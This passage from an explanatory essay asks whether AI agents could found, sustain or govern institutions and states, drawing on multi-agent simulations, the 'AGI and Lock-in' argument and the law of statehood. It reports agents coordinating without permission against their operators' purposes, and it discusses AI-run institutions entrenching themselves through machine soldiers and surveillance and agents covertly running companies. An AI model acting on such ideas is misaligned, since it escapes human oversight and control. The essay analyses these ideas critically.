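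The strongest evidence would be an aim that no minister, engineer or supplier wanted and that persisted for years while their instructions changed. Such a system would have something like the bureaucratic autonomy of a trusted agency, but politicians might never learn that they had given way to it. None of the governments described here has published anything that suggests such an aim. A single model is also unlikely to have one, because the preferences of current models shift when only the setting changes.

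A whole administration might be a better candidate. If the ministry trained each year's system on the previous year's decisions, and each version were slightly stricter, after ten years the office would refuse many more claims, although no version aimed at that and each matched its training closely. This would be drift, and the ministry could stop it by training the next version on files that people had decided. It would start to look like an aim if other systems in the office, such as the one that picks the training files, kept undoing the correction.

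## Could AI agents build and keep up an institution of their own?

People had written the ministry's rules long before any software arrived, so the systems only took over work in an existing institution. AI agents outside any state would have to decide for themselves who belongs, what the rules are and what happens to members that break them. They would also have to keep the institution going after the first agents were gone. Researchers put agents into simulated worlds to study how such groups form. It is harder to study how they last because, as *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) points out, existing simulations mostly cover the short term.

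### Nine farmers and a sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to re-create Hobbes's account of how a state begins. Nine agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Every day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. A victim that conceded permanently became the robber's subordinate and could expect protection from other robbers in return.

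In all four runs of the basic set-up, every agent ended up under a single sovereign, and in one run this happened by day 21. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before there was a sovereign to under 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%.

Much of this followed from the rules. A subordinate could never leave its superior, and if the superior later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. Each concession by an independent agent therefore permanently reduced the number of independent agents by one, so after eight concessions, one of the nine had to be above all the others. Some of the peace also came from the rules, since subordinates could not resist their superiors.

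The agents still had to be willing to concede, which depended on their memory. Agents that remembered only one day took more than ninety days on average to settle on a sovereign, apparently because they forgot how often they had lost. The agents submitted one at a time to whoever was robbing them, which is closer to Hobbes's account of conquest than to his account of founders who covenant with one another.

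### Roles, taxes and town halls

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put larger groups of agents into the video game Minecraft. It told thirty agents with identical personalities to survive together and create an efficient village. Within twenty minutes they had taken on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and they mostly kept to them. When the researchers removed the software that let agents keep track of one another's intentions, the roles didn't last. Nobody had assigned the roles, so this is fairly good evidence that agents can divide up work unaided.

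The researchers fixed much more in advance in their experiment on taxes. A constitution required twenty-five agents to put about 20% of their goods in a community chest at regular intervals. Three others campaigned for or against taxes, and an "election manager" turned the taxpayers' comments into amendments and ran a vote. The taxpayers paid about 20% before the vote. In one run they voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and then paid 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed the same despite the campaigning, so the law itself made a difference.

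But the researchers had supplied the tax, the constitution, the vote and the election manager. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from scratch, because they run on models trained on existing human knowledge. It also says the agents lack robust drives of their own, such as survival and curiosity.

A later experiment supports this. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports forty constitutional conventions, each made up of agents from one family of models playing characters such as an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist. The conventions produced 627 clauses and all agreed on a similar core of provisions, including some original ones about AI. Beyond this core, each family had a recognisable legal outlook. The researchers found little creativity of the kind that changes how people think about a subject, and they recommend using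 such conventions to help human lawmakers, not replace them.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran newer models for much longer. They put ten agents in a simulated town with more than forty places for fifteen days. The agents had assigned roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and a constitution that banned theft, violence and arson. They could change the rules at the town hall with 70% of the vote. An agent that ran out of energy died. Four copies of the town each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

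| Model | Survivors out of ten | Crime | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate voting, with some dissent |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | Some proposals but no votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Extreme | A few proposals |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most voting, and often divided |

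Akkil and colleagues call the Claude town's government stable and deliberative, but on their own scale, an approval rate above 85% suggests that voters are approving proposals as a formality. The agents may agree because all ten run on the same model.

The mixed town passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The survivors spent days on a welcome procedure and published a letter to Lux. The town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Human governments also pass laws that nobody carries out, but they would usually notice that a new member was missing.

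The table gives one run per town, and the result of a single run may be an accident, although Akkil and colleagues repeated each set-up and say the general pattern held. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one world ten times, with fifty agents that had fixed personalities, could write their own memories and had no assigned goals. In every run the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the society, 32 were stable across the runs. Some of the same pairs formed repeatedly, more often than chance would predict even allowing for how sociable each agent was, but this last result did not hold with other models or sets of personalities. Lasting pairs of correspondents are also much less than an institution with rules and offices.

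### Laws for a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishing experiment in which agents could make laws that took effect automatically. Five agents shared a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. The fish they left doubled by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents could catch 50 fish every round indefinitely, and they needed only 35.

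Agents proposed laws as short computer programs that could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. A software checker tested each proposal, and it became law if a majority voted for it. Rehm ran each of eight models five times. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of runs without law-making and 75% of runs with it reached the end without anybody starving. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only a promising sign.

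In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56. The agents could catch only 28 fish a round, enough for four of them, so they had to build up savings or expel someone to avoid starvation. Law-making helped in just one of forty runs. The agents often proposed expulsions, but across all three versions of the game they passed only 1.6% of the proposals that named a victim.

Rehm then took a law from one of the runs and asked agents to vote on altered copies of it. The law got 8% of votes when the preview showed a named member leaving immediately, and 55% when it would expel somebody only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody. Voters understood the delayed version, since about two-thirds of their written reasons for voting on it mentioned the removal.

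A single sentence in the instructions could matter even more. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time when the instructions mentioned a duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when the instructions told them to act in their own interest. Wording affects human voters too, but it seldom decides whether they accept their own expulsion. If agents founded an institution today, whoever wrote their instructions could have more control over it than its members did.

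One explanation, from *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), is that cooperation, norms and punishment matter where a member could gain by acting against the group, and agents built on language models have nothing at stake. In *Artificial Leviathan*, for instance, the designers had to write self-interest into the agents' instructions. Rehm's results complicate this a little, because one model approved its own expulsion bills 85% of the time when they named another agent and 3% of the time when they named itself, as if it had something to lose. But one sentence can remove such an interest, so it is a poor basis for a lasting institution.

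### What emerges and what somebody has to design

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is less artificial than these experiments. It has more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms. Unlike rules, norms are unwritten. Groups enforce them through approval, reputation and the choice of whom to deal with (*Behavior is Not Enough*, 2026).

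This seems to be an institution-like order that no experimenter designed. But people own the agents and can tell them what to post, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that public records can't show how much of Moltbook's early activity came from human prompting. Some of the good behaviour may also come from developers training their models to be polite. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes Manik and Wang's study of 39,026 posts, in which about 18% contained language urging action but toxic replies were rare. They inferred that the agents had developed ways of regulating themselves, but training is an equally simple explanation.

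Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, also cites a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated without permission and developed shared conventions and a division of labour. He concludes that informal practices do emerge among agents, but that they may work against the purposes people set. He therefore proposes seven principles for designing institutions for agents, and illustrates them with a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents:

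| Principle | The problem | In the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Agents can use what others provide without contributing | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Accountable authority | Judges can be biased or entrench themselves | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One body makes decisions that need different standards | Whether a paper is sound is a separate question from how much attention it deserves |
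| Independent views | Agents built on the same model share its errors | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
| Criticism and correction | Agents quickly build on earlier mistakes | Publication is provisional, and replications earn rewards |
| Human direction | A capable group may pursue bad purposes | People set the research goals and agents choose the methods |
| Adaptation | Rules have effects that nobody intended | Researchers compare different rules and revise them |

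Törnberg thinks human institutions can't simply be copied for agents, because these institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations. A scientist who cheats risks a thirty-year career, but an agent that cheats may not exist next week or may return under another name. He would therefore attach responsibility to the people or organisations that operate the agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) similarly argues that norms that arise among agents stay unreliable and inconsistent until formal institutions support them.

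The experiments mostly agree that design matters. *Project Sid*'s taxpayers followed a constitution they were given, and Dai and colleagues' agents could hardly avoid a sovereign. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) concludes more generally that results in artificial societies come from agents embedded in institutions, never from agents alone. That doesn't mean the designer must be human. Rehm's agents wrote working laws, and an agent able to do that could probably copy the rules of a good journal too. Törnberg's sixth principle, that people should keep authority over an institution's purposes, is a recommendation, not a limit on what agents can do. His principles are also untested, though he runs an experimental journal that uses five of them and proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules to see which work.

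### Why human institutions drift

Nobody has watched AI agents maintain an institution for even a year, so arguments about whether they could do so for centuries start from why people usually can't. Henry VI founded Eton College in 1440 to give seventy poor boys a free education. Eton still has seventy scholars, but although no king or parliament decided to reverse the founder's purpose, it is now one of the most expensive schools in Britain, and most of its thirteen hundred pupils come from fee-paying families.

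Staff turnover partly explains such changes. Every few decades an institution replaces all its staff, and the new people learn its purpose from colleagues who never met the founder. They also reinterpret the rules. Each headmaster has to apply a rule about poor boys to families the founder never imagined, and can reasonably choose the reading that suits the school.

Succession does the same thing more suddenly. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in communist Russia and China, because a new leader could abandon the old one's policies. But the importance of succession is uncertain. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, has estimated that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people didn't age, because dictators usually lose power for other reasons first.

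### How an AI institution might avoid drift

Both examples come from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anybody is likely to build one.

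An institution first has to store its values in more detail than writing allows. People still have the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about technologies invented since. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders until it could predict their answers. The institution could then preserve the system and consult it as if the founders were still alive.

The stored system must also survive damage. Suppose each copy of a single binary digit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping in a given year. If the institution keeps five copies and resets them all to the majority value once a year, it will lose the digit only if at least three copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about one in a hundred million per year, or roughly 1% over a million years. With nine copies, the chance over a million years falls to about one in eight million. Each added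 copy makes the storage only slightly more expensive but much safer, and keeping copies in different places makes it less likely that one earthquake or fire will destroy them all.

The institution's staff must then want what the stored values require. Human officials also want other things, such as promotion, rest and a pension. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could eventually build AI systems without these distractions, test them in thousands of simulated emergencies, and perhaps read their reasoning directly. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and they consider this part of their argument less certain than the part about storing the values.

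Even well-built systems might change as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever it faced an important or novel decision. The copy would have had no time to drift, and would need only the facts relevant to the decision. The institution could also reset its ordinary workers often, have other systems supervise those it couldn't reset, and settle doubtful cases by majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds.

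Finally, the institution has to control its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, perhaps because most of the great powers agreed to create it. It could then build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opponent, and watch everybody closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution. Its soldiers would be machines, so they couldn't change sides. Only alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable resources or a disaster on the scale of the universe could then end it.

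The founders wouldn't have to do all this at once. A government might make itself safe for thirty years and use that time to learn how to make itself safe for three hundred, without anyone ever deciding to fix its values permanently.

### Would it really stay the same?

The error correction in this argument works only if the errors are independent. Suppose 101 copies of a system vote on whether a new law fits the founders' wishes, and each copy is wrong about 10% of such questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will practically never be wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, just like a single copy. This problem motivates Törnberg's principle of independent views.

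Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes only against drift that is effectively random. They expect the institution to correct systematic errors by finding the cause and changing the design. But AI copies with the same blind spot may not recognise the error, so the institution could preserve an early mistake for a million years. This undermines the claim that an institution could keep its founders' values, but not the claim that it could stay the same.

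Experience can also change today's agents a great deal. Alisch and colleagues swapped the accumulated memories of pairs of agents running on the same model. On average, an agent given another's memories moved about 60% of the way towards the other's behaviour. Identical agents can therefore become quite different after working in different places, and an institution with thousands of long-serving copies might develop factions. This supports the proposal to consult fresh copies.

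But a fresh copy needs a briefing, and the briefing may decide its answer. Rehm's agents gave opposite verdicts on the same law when one sentence in their reading was changed, and current models' preferences also change with the task in which a question is asked. Whoever wrote the briefings would gain the power that the reset was supposed to remove. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them argue. This would help against a single dishonest adviser, but less so if all the advisers had learned the facts from the same archive. These experiments tested models from 2025 and 2026 in a game about fish, and future systems may be much harder to sway.

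Founders' goals can be too vague to settle later questions, as Eton's headmasters found with the word "poor". Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an institution that makes sure people revere a particular religion. The founders may never have settled whether that allows jokes about its priests, or what to do if the religion splits in two and each half calls the other heretical. A preserved mind would give an answer, but that answer might be a new decision rather than something the founders had thought. If copies gave different answers, nothing in the stored values would show which was right.

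An institution may need to change its rules when circumstances change. Fishing rules that suit a lake of 100 fish can leave everybody starving when the lake has only 56. An institution can adapt its methods while keeping its goals, but what it learns might change its goals too. Finnveden and colleagues say that a very cautious institution could forbid philosophy that seemed likely to unsettle its values, or stop technological and social progress altogether. They find stability most plausible for millions of years on Earth, partly because that is compatible with complete stagnation.

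**Outside competition.** Stagnation is only safe for an institution without rivals. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns for a long time, but it soon rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. If several AI institutions competed, one that refused to learn would probably lose to one that adapted. The argument for lock-in therefore applies to an institution that has already won. A group of AI agents that founded its own institution would begin among states with armies, police and control of the electricity supply, and the argument doesn't explain how the group would become dominant.

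In Finnveden and colleagues' main case, people choose the institution's goals and build machines to serve those goals after their deaths, so the result is more like an extremely durable charitable trust than an institution that AI agents founded for themselves. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AI systems with goals of their own to end up ruling the world if people keep building more capable systems without learning to control them. But a system that wanted its goals to last would have to build successors that shared them, and it might not know how to do that any better than its makers did.

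A stored value lasts only while there are working computers to read it. Chips fail and need replacing, which takes factories, mines, power stations and people or robots to run them. AGI as Finnveden and colleagues define it could do this work, because it could do every human job, including making chips. Until such AGI exists, a group of agents depends on whoever owns its computers. Alisch and colleagues' fifty agents needed 32 specialised chips to keep corresponding, and the researchers could have ended the agents' society by turning off the chips.

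## Could an AI count as a state in law or in fact?

The researchers could have ended the society of fifty agents, but governments are not allowed to end one another. Under the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), no state has the right to intervene in another's affairs, and a state keeps its legal rights even if it is too weak to defend them. An AI body that counted as a state would therefore have some legal protection against a foreign government that wanted to switch it off.

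The Convention, which governments in the Americas agreed in Uruguay, lists four things a state should have: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen countries have ratified it, but the textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* notes that lawyers commonly regard the list as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

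### An island with an AI government

Suppose a republic of small islands can't pay its debts. A group of AI agents has earned a fortune by designing medicines and offers to pay them off. In return, the republic makes its outermost island, home to nine hundred people, independent under a constitution that gives the agents every power of government. The islanders vote in favour because the agents have promised them a hospital.

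Nine hundred people are enough for a population. Kumar points out in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* that Vatican City, with about 1,000, is as much a state as China. It is less clear whether the agents alone would be enough if the islanders left. The Convention doesn't say that a population must be human, presumably because nobody in 1933 considered any other kind. Kumar quotes the international lawyer Lassa Oppenheim, who defined a population as an "aggregate of individuals of both sexes" living as a community, which excludes the agents. Another lawyer, Martin Dixon, requires only a more or less permanent link to a particular territory. The agents could meet that definition if their computers stayed on the island, though they could also move to another country overnight.

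Their legal status is a bigger obstacle. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects. An island with ten thousand AI agents and no people would therefore be legally uninhabited. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes that states create a procedure for recognising an AI system as a person. The criteria might include reasoning, a lasting identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises, and the proposal doesn't claim that any present system meets them. Even if later systems did, an existing state would have to recognise them as persons before they could plausibly be the population of a new one.

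A state's territory doesn't need exact borders. Many countries recognised Albania while its borders were unsettled. But an AI body can't create a territory by buying land. A company that buys a valley in Norway owns it under Norwegian law, and the Norwegian police keep their authority there. Nearly all dry land already belongs to some state, and treaties forbid claims of sovereignty over the high seas and outer space, so a data centre on a ship or a satellite wouldn't have its own territory. A man-made platform wouldn't provide one either. In 1978 a court in Cologne considered Sealand, a wartime platform off the English coast whose occupier had declared it independent in 1967. The court held that a man-made platform isn't territory, and that people who only visit it on business don't form a people.

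An AI body would therefore need a state to give up land, as the republic does. If the agents seized the island by force, the Convention would oblige its members not to recognise the conquest.

Having a government is the requirement the agents could most easily meet, since the Convention doesn't specify who must govern. Kumar adds that the government must be independent. In 1976 South Africa declared Transkei, one of the "homelands" it had set up for Black people, an independent state. The UN did not recognize it, which Kumar attributes to South Africa's control of most of Transkei's budget, although the UN's condemnation of apartheid probably mattered more. The agents' independence would be similarly in doubt if a company in California could retrain them.

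Outside supervision doesn't always rule out statehood, though. Bosnia and Herzegovina is a state even though an international official, the High Representative, oversees its peace settlement and has imposed laws there. A treaty could perhaps let foreign inspectors shut down the agents in an emergency without ending the island's statehood.

The capacity for relations with other states mostly follows from independence, because independence means that no other state has legal authority over the island's dealings. The agents can write to foreign ministries, sign treaties and keep them.

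So the island could meet all four criteria without any change in the rules. But the island would be the state, and the agents would be its government. If the islanders later replaced the agents with an elected council, it would still be the same state. To be a state themselves, the agents would also have to be its people, and that would need a new rule.

### Who decides what counts?

Suppose no foreign government recognises the island. On the declaratory theory of recognition, it is still a state, because statehood is a matter of fact that recognition only acknowledges. The Convention takes this view and provides that a state may defend itself, make laws and organise its courts even before it is recognised. On the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state in law only when other states recognise it.

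Alexander and colleagues draw a similar distinction between kinds of legal person. The law creates companies but only recognises human beings, who exist already. The declaratory theory treats a state like a human being, and the constitutive theory treats it like a company.

The declaratory theory is more favourable to an AI body, because a body that meets the criteria is a state even if hostile governments refuse to recognise it. But no international court or registry checks every new claimant against the criteria, so in practice each government decides for itself. On the constitutive theory, the island might be a state for the three governments that buy its medicines and for nobody else, and there is no agreed number of recognitions that would be enough. Kosovo already has this problem. The United States, Germany and France recognise it, but it isn't a member of the United Nations.

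Whether a territory is recognised as a state often does not match whether it functions as one. Somaliland has had a working government for decades, yet almost no state recognises it. Other states accepted Congo's independence in 1960 although its government could barely function.

Rhodesia is the most worrying precedent for an AI body. In 1965 its white-minority government declared independence from Britain. It had land, people, an army and working ministries, but the United Nations told states not to recognise it, and none did. Kumar takes this as evidence that recognition can outweigh the four criteria. A defender of the declaratory theory could answer that there is a further criterion, that a new state must not deny its people self-determination, the right to decide their own political future. Rhodesia's government denied this to the Black majority. On either explanation, an AI body that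 imposed itself on people would probably be refused statehood, however well it governed. The islanders' vote, and their chance to vote again, would therefore matter a great deal.

### Holding power without recognition

An AI body could also govern without waiting for recognition, as Somaliland does. It would need land, electricity, chips, income, force and people willing to obey it. The "resource constraint thesis" in *How to Count AIs* is that AI agents need resources to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. The most important resource is computing power, though money and energy also matter.

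Suppose the agents on the island need a ten-megawatt data centre with 6,000 chips. Running day and night, it would use 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about 7 million dollars at 80 dollars per megawatt-hour. If each chip costs 30,000 dollars and lasts five years, replacing them would cost another 36 million dollars a year. The agents would have to earn about 43 million dollars a year to keep running, and more to pay for nurses.

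A successful medicine business could earn that much, but finding someone to sell them the chips could be harder. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and those factories depend on machines from one Dutch company. The agents could build solar panels and stop buying electricity, but they couldn't make their own chips on a small island.

Ordinary states also depend on trade, and Kumar stresses that none is self-sufficient. If foreigners stop trading with Cuba, Cubans become poorer, but they still grow food, have children and train new police officers. If foreigners stopped selling chips to the agents, their computing power would shrink each year until they had none. A few governments could eventually end an AI government by refusing export licences for chips.

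| Requirement | How a company gets it | What an independent AI body would need |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Buys or rents it | A state that gives it up, or an army to take it |
| Electricity | Signs a contract with a supplier | Its own power stations and spare parts |
| Chips | Orders them from a manufacturer | Sellers that foreign governments can't stop |
| Income | Sells things and uses a bank | Customers and banks willing to deal with it, or taxpayers |
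| Force | Calls the police | Its own police and soldiers, human or robotic |
| Obedience | Pays its staff and relies on the courts | People who accept its right to command |

Money can buy most of what the first four rows list, but it is much less reliable for the last two. The agents could hire guards, but nine hundred islanders could surround the data centre, and guards who had married islanders might not act against them. Robot guards would be more dependable, as long as somebody maintained them and the agents could pay for parts.

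### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to *Superintelligence and Law*, he means countless highly intelligent models that can use computers and the internet, complete weeks of work without supervision, and collaborate. In a January 2026 essay, he asks what a national security adviser should worry about if such a country suddenly appeared.

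The comparison works well as a description of a threat. The adviser would want to know quickly what the geniuses could do, what they wanted and who commanded them. She should ask the same things about a data centre full of agents that can break into other people's computers. Whether the agents form a state makes little difference here, since a criminal gang can shut down a hospital's computers without being a state.

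The word "country" is misleading in nearly every other respect. During the Second World War, Los Alamos in New Mexico was close to being a town of geniuses. It had several Nobel laureates, a school, a hospital and a fence, and its work changed the balance of power between states. But the US Army ran the site, and the scientists never came close to being a state. A data centre is in much the same position, because it stands on some state's land and usually belongs to a company.

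The adviser should therefore start by calling the company and the government of the place where the data centre is. With a hostile country, she could also threaten something its rulers valued, such as their ports, or pass a warning to the ambassador. She might have nothing comparable to threaten if the agents kept copies of themselves in several countries. If neither the company nor any government could stop them, they would be as hard to deal with as a hostile country, despite having no territory or population.

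### Sensay Island

In 2025 Dan Thomson, the founder of the British AI company Sensay, declared a country with an AI government on an island of about 3.4 square kilometres off Palawan, in the Philippines. The government consists of chatbots modelled on historical figures, including Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister and Sun Tzu as defence minister. People who sign up as "e-residents" can make proposals, which the chatbots debate and vote on. The island's website, quoted by NDTV, calls it a "sovereign micronation".

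Reports differ on who owns the island. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans* reported that Sensay had bought it. In the 2026 CNN report *He declared a new country governed by AI*, McBride says Thomson claimed to have a lease and development rights, but had not responded when asked to confirm the documents. A lease is more plausible, because the Philippine constitution generally prevents foreigners from buying land, though they can lease it for decades.

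The island would remain under Philippine law whether it was leased or owned. Tenants and owners both get their rights from the legal system of the country where the land is, so Philippine police could land there and a court could evict a tenant for unpaid rent. Palawan's government did not answer CNN's request for comment, but its silence doesn't transfer sovereignty.

Sensay Island also falls well short of the Montevideo criteria. Its only resident is a groundskeeper called Mike. About 12,000 people have registered interest in becoming residents, but Thomson expects most arrivals to be visitors and thinks there is room for about thirty villas. No state recognises the island.

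The government also has trouble getting people to obey it. Humans have to carry out the chatbots' decisions, and Thomson told CNN that it is difficult to find somebody impartial who will "actually follow every decision to the letter". Weber's rulers kept their staff loyal with pay and honour. Thomson expects the chatbots to rely on bank cards and cryptocurrency, which they could use to hire contractors. But a contractor could do the work for the money without accepting the Churchill chatbot's right to command him.

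Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that a project with one company and one founder can't claim to be democratic. Thomson replied that people can propose replacement cabinet members and have them put to a vote. But his company supplies the chatbots and can write their instructions. He told Tech.eu that he wants to show governments that AI can serve as a think tank or advisory body, something the project could do without being a country.

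### Property without a country

The agents who paid the republic's debts already had a fortune. Under current law they couldn't have owned one, because an object can't own money. They would need legal personality, the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Legal personality is much easier to get than statehood, because a single legislature can grant it.

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that legal systems have already given legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He sees little question that a state could give it to an AI system too, and thinks other states would probably accept the result. The rights and duties that come with legal personality can vary. A company can usually own property, borrow, make contracts and go to court, whereas Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights without duties.

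In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, that none has to, and that all of them should refrain for now. If every self-driving taxi were a legal person, somebody injured by one might have to sue the taxi, which owns nothing, while the manufacturer kept its profits. The law could require each taxi to carry insurance, but then the insurance would pay the victim and the taxi's legal personality would add very little.

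Some writers have looked to existing company law for a way to give an AI legal status. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that somebody could create a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge and then resign, leaving it with no human members. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured interpretation" of the law. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often ninety days. The founder's agreement would have to override that rule, and a court might well refuse to allow it.

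An AI agent may not need the loophole, though. *How to Count AIs* points out that people can form a limited liability company in Delaware or Wyoming without naming its owners in the public filing. Someone could form one, give an agent the password to its bank account, and stop paying attention. The agent would run the company while the human owned it on paper, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

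The same article proposes a more open arrangement, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Suppose a retired chemist registers one to sell designs for medicines. A public record shows that she owns it. She gives a secure digital certificate to one agent, the manager. Only contracts that carry this certificate bind the A-corp, so a power company can check for it before signing. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to 500 dollars on laboratory supplies. If the A-corp commits fraud, the victim can sue it and collect from its assets. The chemist may also have to pay if she could reasonably have prevented the harm.

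The proposal relies on the A-corp's assets to make its agents behave. The agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the manager has a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly should lose their resources and go out of business. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the survivors will act like single agents with lasting goals, so the threat of damages will deter them.

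Chesterman objects to this in an earlier article, arguing that fines work on companies because they influence human managers, and that a fine would influence an AI system only if its programming made it care about money. The resource constraint thesis is a good reply, because an agent that cares only about medicines still needs money to make them. But the reply assumes that agents have stable goals, which current models may lack. Badly run human companies can also survive for years, and a company that is nearly bankrupt has little to lose from a fine.

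Still, if a legislature created A-corps, the chemist's A-corp could own land, build a data centre, order chips and earn the 43 million dollars a year. It would depend on the police and courts of the state where it was registered to use force and secure obedience. A bank wouldn't accept its instructions, and an employee wouldn't trust it to pay her, unless those courts enforced its contracts. Even if it became very rich, it would be no more independent, because the state could confiscate what it owned.

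The nearest thing to this so far is an experiment that Brensing (2026), who campaigns for AI rights, is developing with limited companies in the European Union.

An AI body could have standing in international law without being a state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that international organisations such as the United Nations have legal personality as far as they need it for their tasks (Ivanova, 2019, *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence under International Law*). If the river authority's three provinces were countries, they could create it by treaty, let AI agents run it, and allow it to own dams and sign agreements with other governments. It would have only the powers the treaty gave it, and its members could take them back.

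Some American states want to rule out legal personality for AI in advance. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call such proposals "exclusion bills". Idaho passed one in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws probably wouldn't stop the chemist, because her company would be the legal person and she would own it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

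California has addressed blame for harm caused by AI, but not AI's legal status. Since 1 January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Under a rule like that, the makers of the self-driving taxis couldn't escape a lawsuit by saying the taxi had made the decision itself.
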